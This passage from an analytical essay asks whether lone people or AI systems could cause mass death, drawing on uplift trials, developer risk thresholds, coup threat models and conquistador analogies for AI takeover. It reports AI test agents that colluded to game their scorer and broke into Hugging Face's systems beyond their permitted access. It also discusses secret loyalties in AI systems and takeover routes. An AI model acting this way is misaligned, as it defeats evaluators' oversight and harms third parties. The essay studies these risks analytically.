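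Survival selection can therefore matter only for means that would kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone, and nobody had such means before the nuclear age. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats survivorship bias in the data on wars as negligible before 1960 and says that the risk has been considerably higher since, mainly because of nuclear weapons. But even a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably leave many survivors, so Q would not be close to zero.

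The clearest all-or-nothing case comes from physicists who have asked whether a particle accelerator could set off a process that destroys the planet. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that for billions of years cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than accelerators produce, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. On Thomas's view, the Earth's survival is still good evidence that accelerators are safe.

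A weapon that a lone agent could build would rarely be like this. Someone trying to kill everyone with a disease would probably fail at first, and some of the failures would kill hundreds or thousands of people. If many people had tried, we should see several such failures in the record, and our survival can't explain their absence either.

Ćirković and colleagues also have a more general model, in which several disasters could happen and each has some chance of killing everyone. The more disasters people have lived through, the less likely it is that most disasters are fatal. But if they have never seen one, they can't learn how deadly it would be. We are in roughly that position with lone agents. Even if the missing cases are good evidence that such attacks are rare, we can't learn from them whether the first one would kill millions or everyone.

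### How killers become movements

Hong Xiuquan failed the Chinese civil service examinations several times and came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. For years he was a village teacher with a few converts. His following then grew into an army that captured Nanjing during the Taiping Rebellion, a war that killed at least 20 million people.

Hong was harmless until he gathered followers, so his victims appear in the record as casualties of a war. Anyone else whose plan needs helpers either fails to find them and kills few people, or finds them and ends up leading a movement, an army or a state. If killing millions has always taken many people, lone agents will be missing from the record by definition, no matter how many individuals have wanted to kill on that scale.

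The categories in the data reinforce this. Steinhardt's list has no category for individuals, so if one person had released a plague, its victims would appear under epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb include some of history's bloodiest dictatorships, such as Stalin's, in their data on armed conflict, to be consistent with earlier work.

Classification makes structures look more dangerous compared with agents, because it counts deaths that depended heavily on one person's decisions as structural. Reclassifying those deaths wouldn't produce any lone agents, because Hong and Stalin still needed their followers. But it would weaken the structural explanation, since in many of the worst events an agent was using the structure for a purpose.

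The boundaries of an event also affect how large it looks. Cirillo and Taleb point out that some writers count the Mongol invasions as a single event, while others divide them into between 12 and 55 conflicts. A historian could likewise treat the European wars from the Franco-Prussian War to World War II as one event. Lumping makes structural events look bigger, but it does the same for some individuals, since Shipman's toll is the sum of more than 200 separate murders.

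### Gaps in the older record

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 29 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity between the years 1 and 1500, or about one every 52 years. Since 1500 there has been one every ten years. If the true rate was constant, the list is missing nearly 120 catastrophes from the earlier period. This estimate is rough, because the true rate may well have changed.

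Many of the missing events must have happened where no written records survive. Cirillo and Taleb have no data on conflicts in the Americas or Australia before Europeans arrived. They are confident that historians would notice a million casualties, but in the year 1000, when about 300 million people were alive, an event needed to kill only 300,000 to reach 0.1% of the population. Almost all the missing catastrophes would be wars, famines and epidemics, since it is hard to see how one person could have killed 300,000 with the tools of the time. So at this scale, the gaps make structures look less dangerous than they were.

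Exaggerated death tolls have the opposite effect. Some writers put the death toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 36 million, but Cirillo and Taleb think it may have been 13 million, because the higher figure relies on a census taken after the census officials had scattered.

Records of attacks that killed tens or hundreds probably omit lone killers more often than organized groups. A chronicler would record a war but might never hear of a poisoner, and after a city burned it was often impossible to say who had started the fire. Sometimes people tried to erase the culprit from the record. When Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in 356 BC to make himself famous, the Ephesians reportedly forbade anyone to mention his name. We know his name because a historian wrote it down anyway. A complete record would therefore contain more lone killers, but nearly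 all of them would have killed too few people to affect the comparison at the scale of millions.

### Plots that failed or stayed secret

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, lied to buy three vials of plague bacteria from a company that supplied microbes to researchers. The company became suspicious, and investigators recovered the vials from his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Harris said he was studying defences against the disease, and nobody knows whether he would have harmed anyone.

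Foiled attempts never enter a list of deaths, so such lists understate how often individuals try to kill, and make them look less dangerous than they would be if nobody stopped them. If the police stop nine out of ten attempts, for example, the ceiling of two in a million per year for Sotos's 180,000 authors rises to about 20 in a million for attempts. The lower figure is the better guide to future deaths only if the police keep stopping the same share of attempts.

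States also hide things, and they have more power to do so than individuals. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. The story of Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo took about 40 years to become widely known. Police forces often announce the plots they foil, whereas governments classify their own near misses, so secrecy may hide more of the danger posed by states than of the danger posed by individuals.

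Millions of deaths are hard to hide. The Chinese government concealed the famine of 1959–1961, but demographers worked out its scale in the 1980s from census and survey data. Foiled plots and secrecy can distort estimates of how willing people are to kill, but they probably don't conceal a lone agent who killed millions.

We also cannot assume that the police would catch the same share of more capable attackers. Recruits gave RISE away, and Harris had to buy his bacteria from a supplier who could become suspicious. A plotter who needed neither recruits nor suppliers would give the police far fewer chances to find him.

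## Does AI give individuals the means they lacked?

AI might give lone killers what they lacked in the past: expert skill, labour, and helpers who don't refuse. People made similar predictions before chatbots existed, and two well-known scientists once bet on one about biotechnology.

### A bet on a million casualties

The British astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as an attack. People who needed hospital treatment counted as casualties, and the casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake.

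Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organised terrorists, but also about "individual weirdos" like those who write computer viruses. He thought governments would enforce any rules about as well as they enforce drug laws. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, written on behalf of both men, Rees (2021) adds that building a nuclear weapon requires conspicuous, specialised equipment, while biotechnology uses small-scale equipment that also has ordinary uses.

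Pinker replied that people overestimate the chance of anything they can easily imagine, and that pessimists get credit for being serious. He argued that if an extreme and specific type of event has never happened, it is unlikely to happen. He also thought that very few people want senseless destruction, that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe, and that complicated plots tend to go wrong.

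The absence of past cases is weak support for Pinker's view if hardly anyone could engineer such a microbe before 2020. His point that few people are both murderous and skilled is much stronger, because it directly concerns motives and means. AI could weaken this argument by increasing the fraction of people with the skill.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people. Rees and Pinker agreed to wait anyway, because they couldn't dismiss a laboratory leak in Wuhan. In 2022 they changed the terms so that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had said a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

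Shortly before that deadline, the science writer Matt Ridley reported that none of the agencies looked likely to say so, which would make Pinker the winner. Ridley believes in a leak, and both bettors told him that they now leaned that way too, with Pinker putting the probability at 0.6. In March 2026, however, Science-Based Medicine, a website that scrutinises medical claims, argued that the science still made a natural origin much more likely. Under its terms, the bet could therefore be settled while the origin of the virus remained in dispute.

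If a leak started the pandemic, a research accident has already killed millions of people, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*. Rees's prediction would then have come true as he worded it, but his worry about lone attackers would be no better supported, because an accident is not evidence about propensity. A virus laboratory also has staff, funders and managers. A leak could even support the structural explanation if competition for grants or publications had pushed many laboratories towards risky experiments, because another of them might well have had a similar accident.

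A leak would still be relevant to the question of means, because it would show that a laboratory can hold a virus able to kill millions, which an insider could in principle release deliberately. But the people working there presumably didn't know how far the virus would spread, and without that knowledge an insider would have lacked part of the means.

### Knowledge and skill

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, as saying that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. He answers that most people don't want to commit it, and that the few who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears this could change because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

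The risk depends partly on how many people have both the motive and the skill to start a deadly epidemic. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could engineer a suitable virus, or about one person in 90,000. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world would start such an epidemic if they could, and that this wish is unrelated to their training. The expected number with the skill is then 1,000 / 90,000, or about 0.01. If AI gave that skill to one person in 100, the expected number would be ten. The real overlap could be larger or smaller, because training and motive may be related. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, deliberately recruited scientists.

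Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Tabarrok compares it to repairing a washing machine, where a tutor who helps with each problem is far more useful than a manual. If the comparison holds, AI might provide some of the tacit knowledge that Aum seems to have lacked.

The best test so far is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), with Righetti as one of the senior authors. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use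 the best large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The results surprised nearly everyone:

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
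| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people out of 77 succeeded in one group and five out of 76 in the other, which is no meaningful difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So the tasks were harder than the forecasters thought, but the result doesn't show that the models were useless.

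Other measures looked better for AI. It seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, though they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

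The estimated gain for the three central tasks together is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If the tasks were independent, a gain of 1.42 on each would make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely. A likely reason for the lower estimate is that the tasks aren't independent, since someone careful enough to succeed at one has a better chance at the others, with or without AI.

The trial also gives some reason to doubt the comparison with a tutor. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices would have had trouble noticing. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. They may have been bad at using them, since 40% of the group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

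These results may overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. The researchers provided a laboratory and its supplies, split the work into separate tasks and made some of them easier than in reality. But the participants had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and a determined person could spend years. The models are also old by now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports Anthropic's view that older models such as Claude Opus 4, which the participants could use, were unable to give a skilled user much help with dangerous biology, and that its newer ones can handle far more complex work. No public trial of similar size seems to have tested the models of 2026.

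### The developers' own thresholds

Without such a trial, the main evidence about newer models comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also concluded that later models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model still has weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a smaller line of models, as having CB-1 capabilities.

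The company "treats" a model as having CB-1 capabilities when it decides to apply the matching safeguards, and that decision does not show that a novice can build a weapon with the model's help. Even if a novice could, many existing weapons would not let one person kill millions. Aum had a nerve agent and several people to release it, and killed thirteen. CB-2 covers more dangerous weapons, but it mainly concerns well-resourced teams rather than lone agents.

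Anthropic also makes these judgements about its own products. It reports outside testing of its models' ability to do AI research, but outsiders who want to check the biological findings have to rely largely on what it publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* checked the finding for a September model in this way and noted that it depends heavily on labour-intensive tests, which are hard for others to repeat. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

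The threshold has changed as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* says that CB-2 used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so "CB-2 not reached" may not mean quite the same thing in September as it did in the spring.

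In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, a scientist used Claude to prepare a grant application for risky work on a mosquito-borne virus, apparently for a military research body. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether the research was for weapons or medicine, but the users had hidden its purpose, and the company banned their accounts.

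Experts disagree about how much AI mattered in these cases. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who thought researchers could have managed every example without AI, but that it put the methods within reach of more people. The biologist Kevin Esvelt said none of it was evidence of an imminent attack, but it worried him very much. The users were scientists, and at least one seems to have been working for an institution. That fits the idea that AI first helps people who already have most of the means, and so far we can learn little from these cases about an angry individual at home.

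Such a person would also need materials and access to a model that will help. AI cannot physically provide a dangerous microbe, and suppliers can still become suspicious, as one did of Larry Wayne Harris. Access to such a model depends on the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved customers can use Mythos. The safeguards also block harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% for this reason, while still barring virology and toxicology. Tabarrok asks what will happen with open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, without an account that the developer could ban.

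### Labour

Skill isn't enough for a project that takes thousands of hours of work. The clearest evidence that AI can supply labour as well as advice comes from attacks on computer networks, because an AI system can carry them out without any physical work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network and tested whether models could take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control, and AISI estimated that it would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches or beats two other newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on every cyber test the company reports. Anthropic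 saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the same model would succeed against a well-defended company. But the result directly measures work that used to need an expert. The experts' 20 hours are only half a working week, but someone with enough money could run many copies of a model at once. A hundred copies might do the work of a hundred experts if the job can be divided that way. Large groups of people lose time to coordination, and nobody knows how much time groups of AI systems would lose.

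Taking over a network is far from enough to kill people on a large scale. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later named a delayed blood test as one of several causes of a patient's death. Cyberattacks have killed very few people, even though states with thousands of skilled hackers have carried out many of them, which suggests that a shortage of skilled labour isn't the only obstacle. An attack on water or electricity supplies could kill many more, but the number would depend on how long the outage lasted and how well engineers and hospitals coped.

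A chatbot cannot do the physical labour of guarding, transporting, requisitioning and shooting, which made up most of the work in the worst atrocities. AI could replace those workers only by controlling machines, which someone would have to build, fuel and repair.

### Helpers who never refuse

People who want to seize power need loyal followers even more than they need labour. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders sent tanks into Moscow to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament, but the troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

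In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this kind of restraint. Even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and other workers, but would no longer need it if AI systems could do their work. In a forum summary of the paper, they write that a small group or even one person could then stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

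They describe three ways AI would make this easier. A leader, such as a head of government, could replace the people under him with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they would keep when an army or ministry later adopted them. And a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves, which would give them better strategy, weapons and hacking than anyone who might oppose them. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to power: taking over an existing army, building a private one, and winning an election and then using AI to dismantle the checks on the winner.

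The argument extends Kelly's idea that large projects meet resistance from the people they need. One advantage it has over the argument about biological weapons is that we know people often try to seize power when they think they can. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about seven a year, and roughly half succeeded. Individuals rarely have either the motive or the means for mass killing, but the motive for a coup is common, so anything that makes coups easier could have a large effect.

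The most obvious objection is that the argument assumes AI systems better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Anthropic's finding that its models can't yet replace scarce experts in one dangerous field suggests that AI had not fully reached that level in 2026, although a plotter might need less. The argument also depends on several steps of reasoning about the future, and nobody has tested any of them in a real government.

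A second difficulty is replacing the people. A general who wants to swap his soldiers for machines will depend for years on engineers, suppliers and the soldiers themselves, who would have plenty of time to object. But they may not realise what is happening, since a government could automate its army for ordinary reasons and a later leader could misuse the result. A secret loyalty built into the machines would be especially hard to resist, because nobody would know there was anything to object to.

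AI systems might refuse too. Developers already train them to refuse harmful requests, and a system that reliably refused to help with a coup would do more to stop one than soldiers who are afraid of being shot. Current systems are not that reliable. In Anthropic's tests on computer-security tasks, run without the model's usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against helping with coups, check their systems for hidden loyalties and avoid giving a few people sole access. These measures would have to constrain the people who run the AI companies, because they are among the most likely plotters.

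A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong adds that the plotter would have to trust the AI. He couldn't easily have people watch over it while it helped him push those same people aside, so he might be handing power to a system with aims of its own. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, though perhaps not a desperate or overconfident one.

Human refusal may also be a weaker restraint than the argument assumes. Most of the policemen at Józefów took part in the shooting though they could have declined. Refusal seems to matter more in a coup, when nobody yet knows who will be in charge and each soldier has reason to avoid the losing side. So AI might change the chance of seizing power more than it changes what an established dictator can do to his victims.

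Most successful coup plotters have killed far fewer than the 8 million people that would count as mass death today, and someone who took over a country with obedient machines might have no wish to kill anyone. But if he did, fewer people could stop him. He would also lose one ordinary reason to keep the population fed and healthy, because he would no longer need it to work or fight. Nobody knows how often rulers in that position would let millions die, because no ruler has ever been in it.

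This threat and Amodei's would empower different people. Easy access to expertise could empower very large numbers of people whom nobody has selected. Loyal AI workers would mostly empower perhaps a few hundred heads of state, senior officers and leaders of AI companies. The first group could be so much larger that the two could present similar risks even if each person in the second were thousands of times more likely to act.

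### From tasks to deaths

Hong and colleagues measured how many people finished tasks in a laboratory, and AISI measured how many steps of an attack a model completed. Neither could measure deaths, so estimating deaths from their results requires a model of everything else an attacker has to do.

Suppose that an attack has five stages, and that someone who tries it has a 10% chance of getting through each. The chance of success is

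0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

If AI doubles the chance of success at one stage, it doubles the total chance, to 1 in 50,000. If it doubles the chance at all five, it multiplies the total by 2⁵ = 32, to about 1 in 3,000. If it makes one stage certain and leaves the other four unchanged, the total rises tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. So an AI that tutors very well may add little danger if the main obstacle is getting materials or avoiding the police, while a modest improvement at every stage could add a lot.

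Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, the yearly chance of a lone wolf starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people is 0.15%. If AI made every such attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to about 0.2%. At the top of the trial's interval, it would be 0.4%. These figures are very rough, because they apply a trial of novices doing separate tasks to an estimate that mostly concerns people who already have the skill.

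The larger effect would come from newly capable people. Suppose AI made another million people as capable as the 89,000 in the estimate. Righetti's rates for people with less training are 0.01 to 0.03 attempts per million people each year. If one attempt in five succeeded, the additional million would add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attempt, more than everyone else combined. Ten million would add 2 to 6 percentage points.

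Even those rates might be too low. People without training may rarely attempt a biological attack partly because they see no chance of succeeding, and if so, more of them would try once they could succeed. But AI could give people the skill without the patience for months of laboratory work, and many would give up, as some of the trial's paid volunteers did.

All these figures concern epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, and mass death today means 800 times as many. Experiments on novices or chatbots can't measure how often an epidemic that passes the first threshold would reach the second, because that depends on the disease and on how quickly governments respond.

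## Does an AI system acting on its own count as a lone agent?

AI might help people kill, but it might also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. A lone agent needs no willing help from others. Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied, so whether it qualifies depends on whether its copies count as "others".

### Two ways to reach a global scale

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt looks for what past catastrophes and animal extinctions have in common. Most of the causes he found fall into three groups: natural events that are large from the start, such as droughts and changes in climate; organisms that multiply in a population with no defences, such as new pathogens and invasive species; and coordinated groups of humans, who fight wars, hunt and clear land. He concludes that anything with a global impact must either start at a global scale or reach it through self-replication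 or coordination.

A single person can't copy himself, and a child takes about twenty years to raise and may not share his plans. He can coordinate with other people only if they agree. The closest he can come to either is to start something that spreads by itself, like a fire in Edo or an epidemic. This is a form of the capability explanation, since one person starts with little power and has no way to multiply it.

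Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run thousands of copies at the same time, all with the same skills. Steinhardt therefore counts AI as a self-replicator, and says it can adapt quickly to new data. He also expects AI systems to coordinate well, because developers might train them to cooperate in groups of any size, whereas humans evolved to work together in groups of about 150. An AI system might be able to plan, unlike a virus, and to multiply without the years an army needs to recruit and train.

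Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of all mammals died out, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate. Steinhardt follows a review that blames mainly humans, with climate change as an important contributor. No single hunter could have wiped out a species, but humans together could do great damage because they spread across the world, hunted in groups, used tools and could live on many different foods.

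Steinhardt also gives two reasons to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. No earlier technology has caused one by his definition, which should lower our estimate of the risk from AI, and AI might help to prevent famines or unrest. He replies that many technologies have such benefits, but almost none can replicate, adapt and coordinate.

His rule that a global effect needs either a global start or a means of growth is close to a truism, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. It matters here because one reason no lone human appears in the record of mass death is that a lone human can't multiply, and that limit may not apply to AI.

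### What counts as one AI?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell a story set in 2030 in which someone asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some small, cheap ones. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Did one assistant do this, or eighteen, or some larger group that includes the other models?

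Arbel and his co-authors, who are lawyers and a philosopher, ask whom the law should hold responsible for an AI system's actions. They distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI system's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a stable unit with coherent goals. Thick identity is much harder to establish because an AI system has no body. A single conversation can move between computer chips in different parts of the world, and a group of copies may share one goal or have several that conflict.

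There are at least four ways to count agents. One could count running copies, each with its own task and memory, or sets of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which all its copies share. One could also count shared goals, so that everything working towards the same end is one agent, or decisions, so that an agent is whatever decides what the group will do. All four usually give the same answer for a human being, because one body contains one brain with its own aims and choices, but they can give very different answers for AI.

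### Seven hundred attackers, or one?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and records for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tests of hacking skill, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks often looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

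About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had cheated. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The attack looks like a different type of risk depending on how we count the attackers.

| What counts as one agent | Number in the attack | Apparent source of risk |
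|---|---|---|
| A running copy | About 700 | Structure: many agents influencing one another |
| A set of weights | Two, with one far more common | Accident: a model that behaves in unintended ways |
| A shared goal | Roughly one | A single AI system pursuing its own aim |
| A decision | About a dozen coordinators and hundreds of followers | An organised group |

If each running copy is an agent, the attack looks structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because changing any one copy's behaviour would have made little difference. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the attack still went ahead.

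Counting sets of weights leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, because about 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had trained the research model differently, there might have been no attack. Of 533 agents already on the message board several hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, which suggests a shared disposition. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never reached the board, so each copy's circumstances probably mattered too.

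The agents arguably shared a goal, since all those with impossible tasks would have gained from a general way to fool the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. Other agents recruited them, choosing ones with little computing budget left. But the agents didn't share every goal. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments abandoned its own attempt because the experiment might spoil its result. Wijk and colleagues also found agents trading favours and getting into conflicts over shared work.

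If we count by decision, the attackers look like an organisation. No agent commanded all the others. But one agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Other agents led the attack itself. They developed rules for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job, though the rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

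A structural account could also start earlier, with the company. OpenAI had paused some tests a few days before, after the agents' activity caused an outage, and restarted them on 7 July. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so we can't tell from it whether competition influenced the decision to restart.

### Counting chances to refuse

For the purposes of risk, it may be best to count how many independent chances there are for someone to refuse. In the earlier calculation, each human helper had a 1% chance of exposing a plot. With 700 such helpers, the chance that nobody does is

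0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If the helpers are 700 copies that always behave alike, they either all expose the plot or all keep quiet, and the chance that nobody exposes it is 99%. Real copies fall somewhere between behaving identically and behaving independently, because they have different tasks and memories. A large group of copies could therefore do as much work as an organisation while offering little more resistance than one person. By this measure, the July attackers were closer to a lone agent than 700 human hackers would have been, though their disagreements show that they weren't quite one.

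Sotos's model had the problem that holders who act alike provide less evidence than independent ones, and copies of one model may act very much alike. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n agents have an average correlation ρ between their choices, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 700 copies are worth about ten independent agents, and with a correlation of 0.5, only two. Nobody has measured the correlation for the July agents, and it would probably change with the situation.

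The incident is good evidence of coordination, one of Steinhardt's two means of growth. The group was several times larger than 150 and, in the investigators' view, achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But the incident isn't evidence of self-replication, the other means, because OpenAI's researchers had launched the agents.

Some details are less certain than the headcounts. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could redact what they published. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

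### Cortés and Pizarro

No group of AI copies has a historical precedent, but small groups of people have taken over much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, describes three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he captured the capital of the Aztecs, an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

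Kokotajlo argues that the invaders' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. The Spaniards' guns were slow to reload, and many Spaniards died in battle. In several of Afonso's battles, the other side had more cannons. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' success also depended on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them.

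The conquerors also knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo argues that if the conquerors could win anyway, an AI system might take over without godlike powers, as long as it was somewhat better than its opponents at the things that mattered.

James Miller, who compiled *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, also thinks "modest advantages" were enough for Cortés. He argues that a small force needs to capture only a few levers of power. Once Pizarro held the emperor Atahualpa, for example, the Incas' own chain of command worked in his favour.

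### Disease, civil war and allies

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments on the AI Impacts essay that the main cause was disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir. Their deaths led to a civil war between two of the emperor's surviving sons, and Pizarro arrived just after one of them, Atahualpa, had won. By one account he cites, smallpox killed 60–90% of the population within a few years. Barnett adds that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that had devastated the Americas.

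Kokotajlo replied that disease could account for only part of the advantage. Suppose a small force defeated a society 10,000 times its size. If disease had made the society 90% weaker, the force would still have overcome odds of 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because its leaders are dead and nobody can organise a defence. If it lost 99.9% of its strength, the odds would be only ten to one, and victory would be much less surprising.

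They also disagreed about Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. Barnett thought his conquests were less impressive because he took mostly trading ports rather than whole civilisations. Kokotajlo pointed out that one of those ports, Malacca, was a city-state with a much larger army than Afonso's. Kokotajlo added a caveat to the essay that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. He isn't a historian, and the dispute depends on how much a society can lose before it stops functioning, which neither he nor Barnett measured.

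The role of local allies is easier to establish. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely diplomatic, since a conqueror can start small and gain allies for the next battle with each victory. A commenter added that the peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another and sought allies of their own, and that the Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place.

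When someone at the talk asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve had wandered the Americas, found little, and starved or met a similar fate. Pizarro and Cortés nearly did too. Small forces therefore didn't win reliably, although most that failed never found an empire to conquer.

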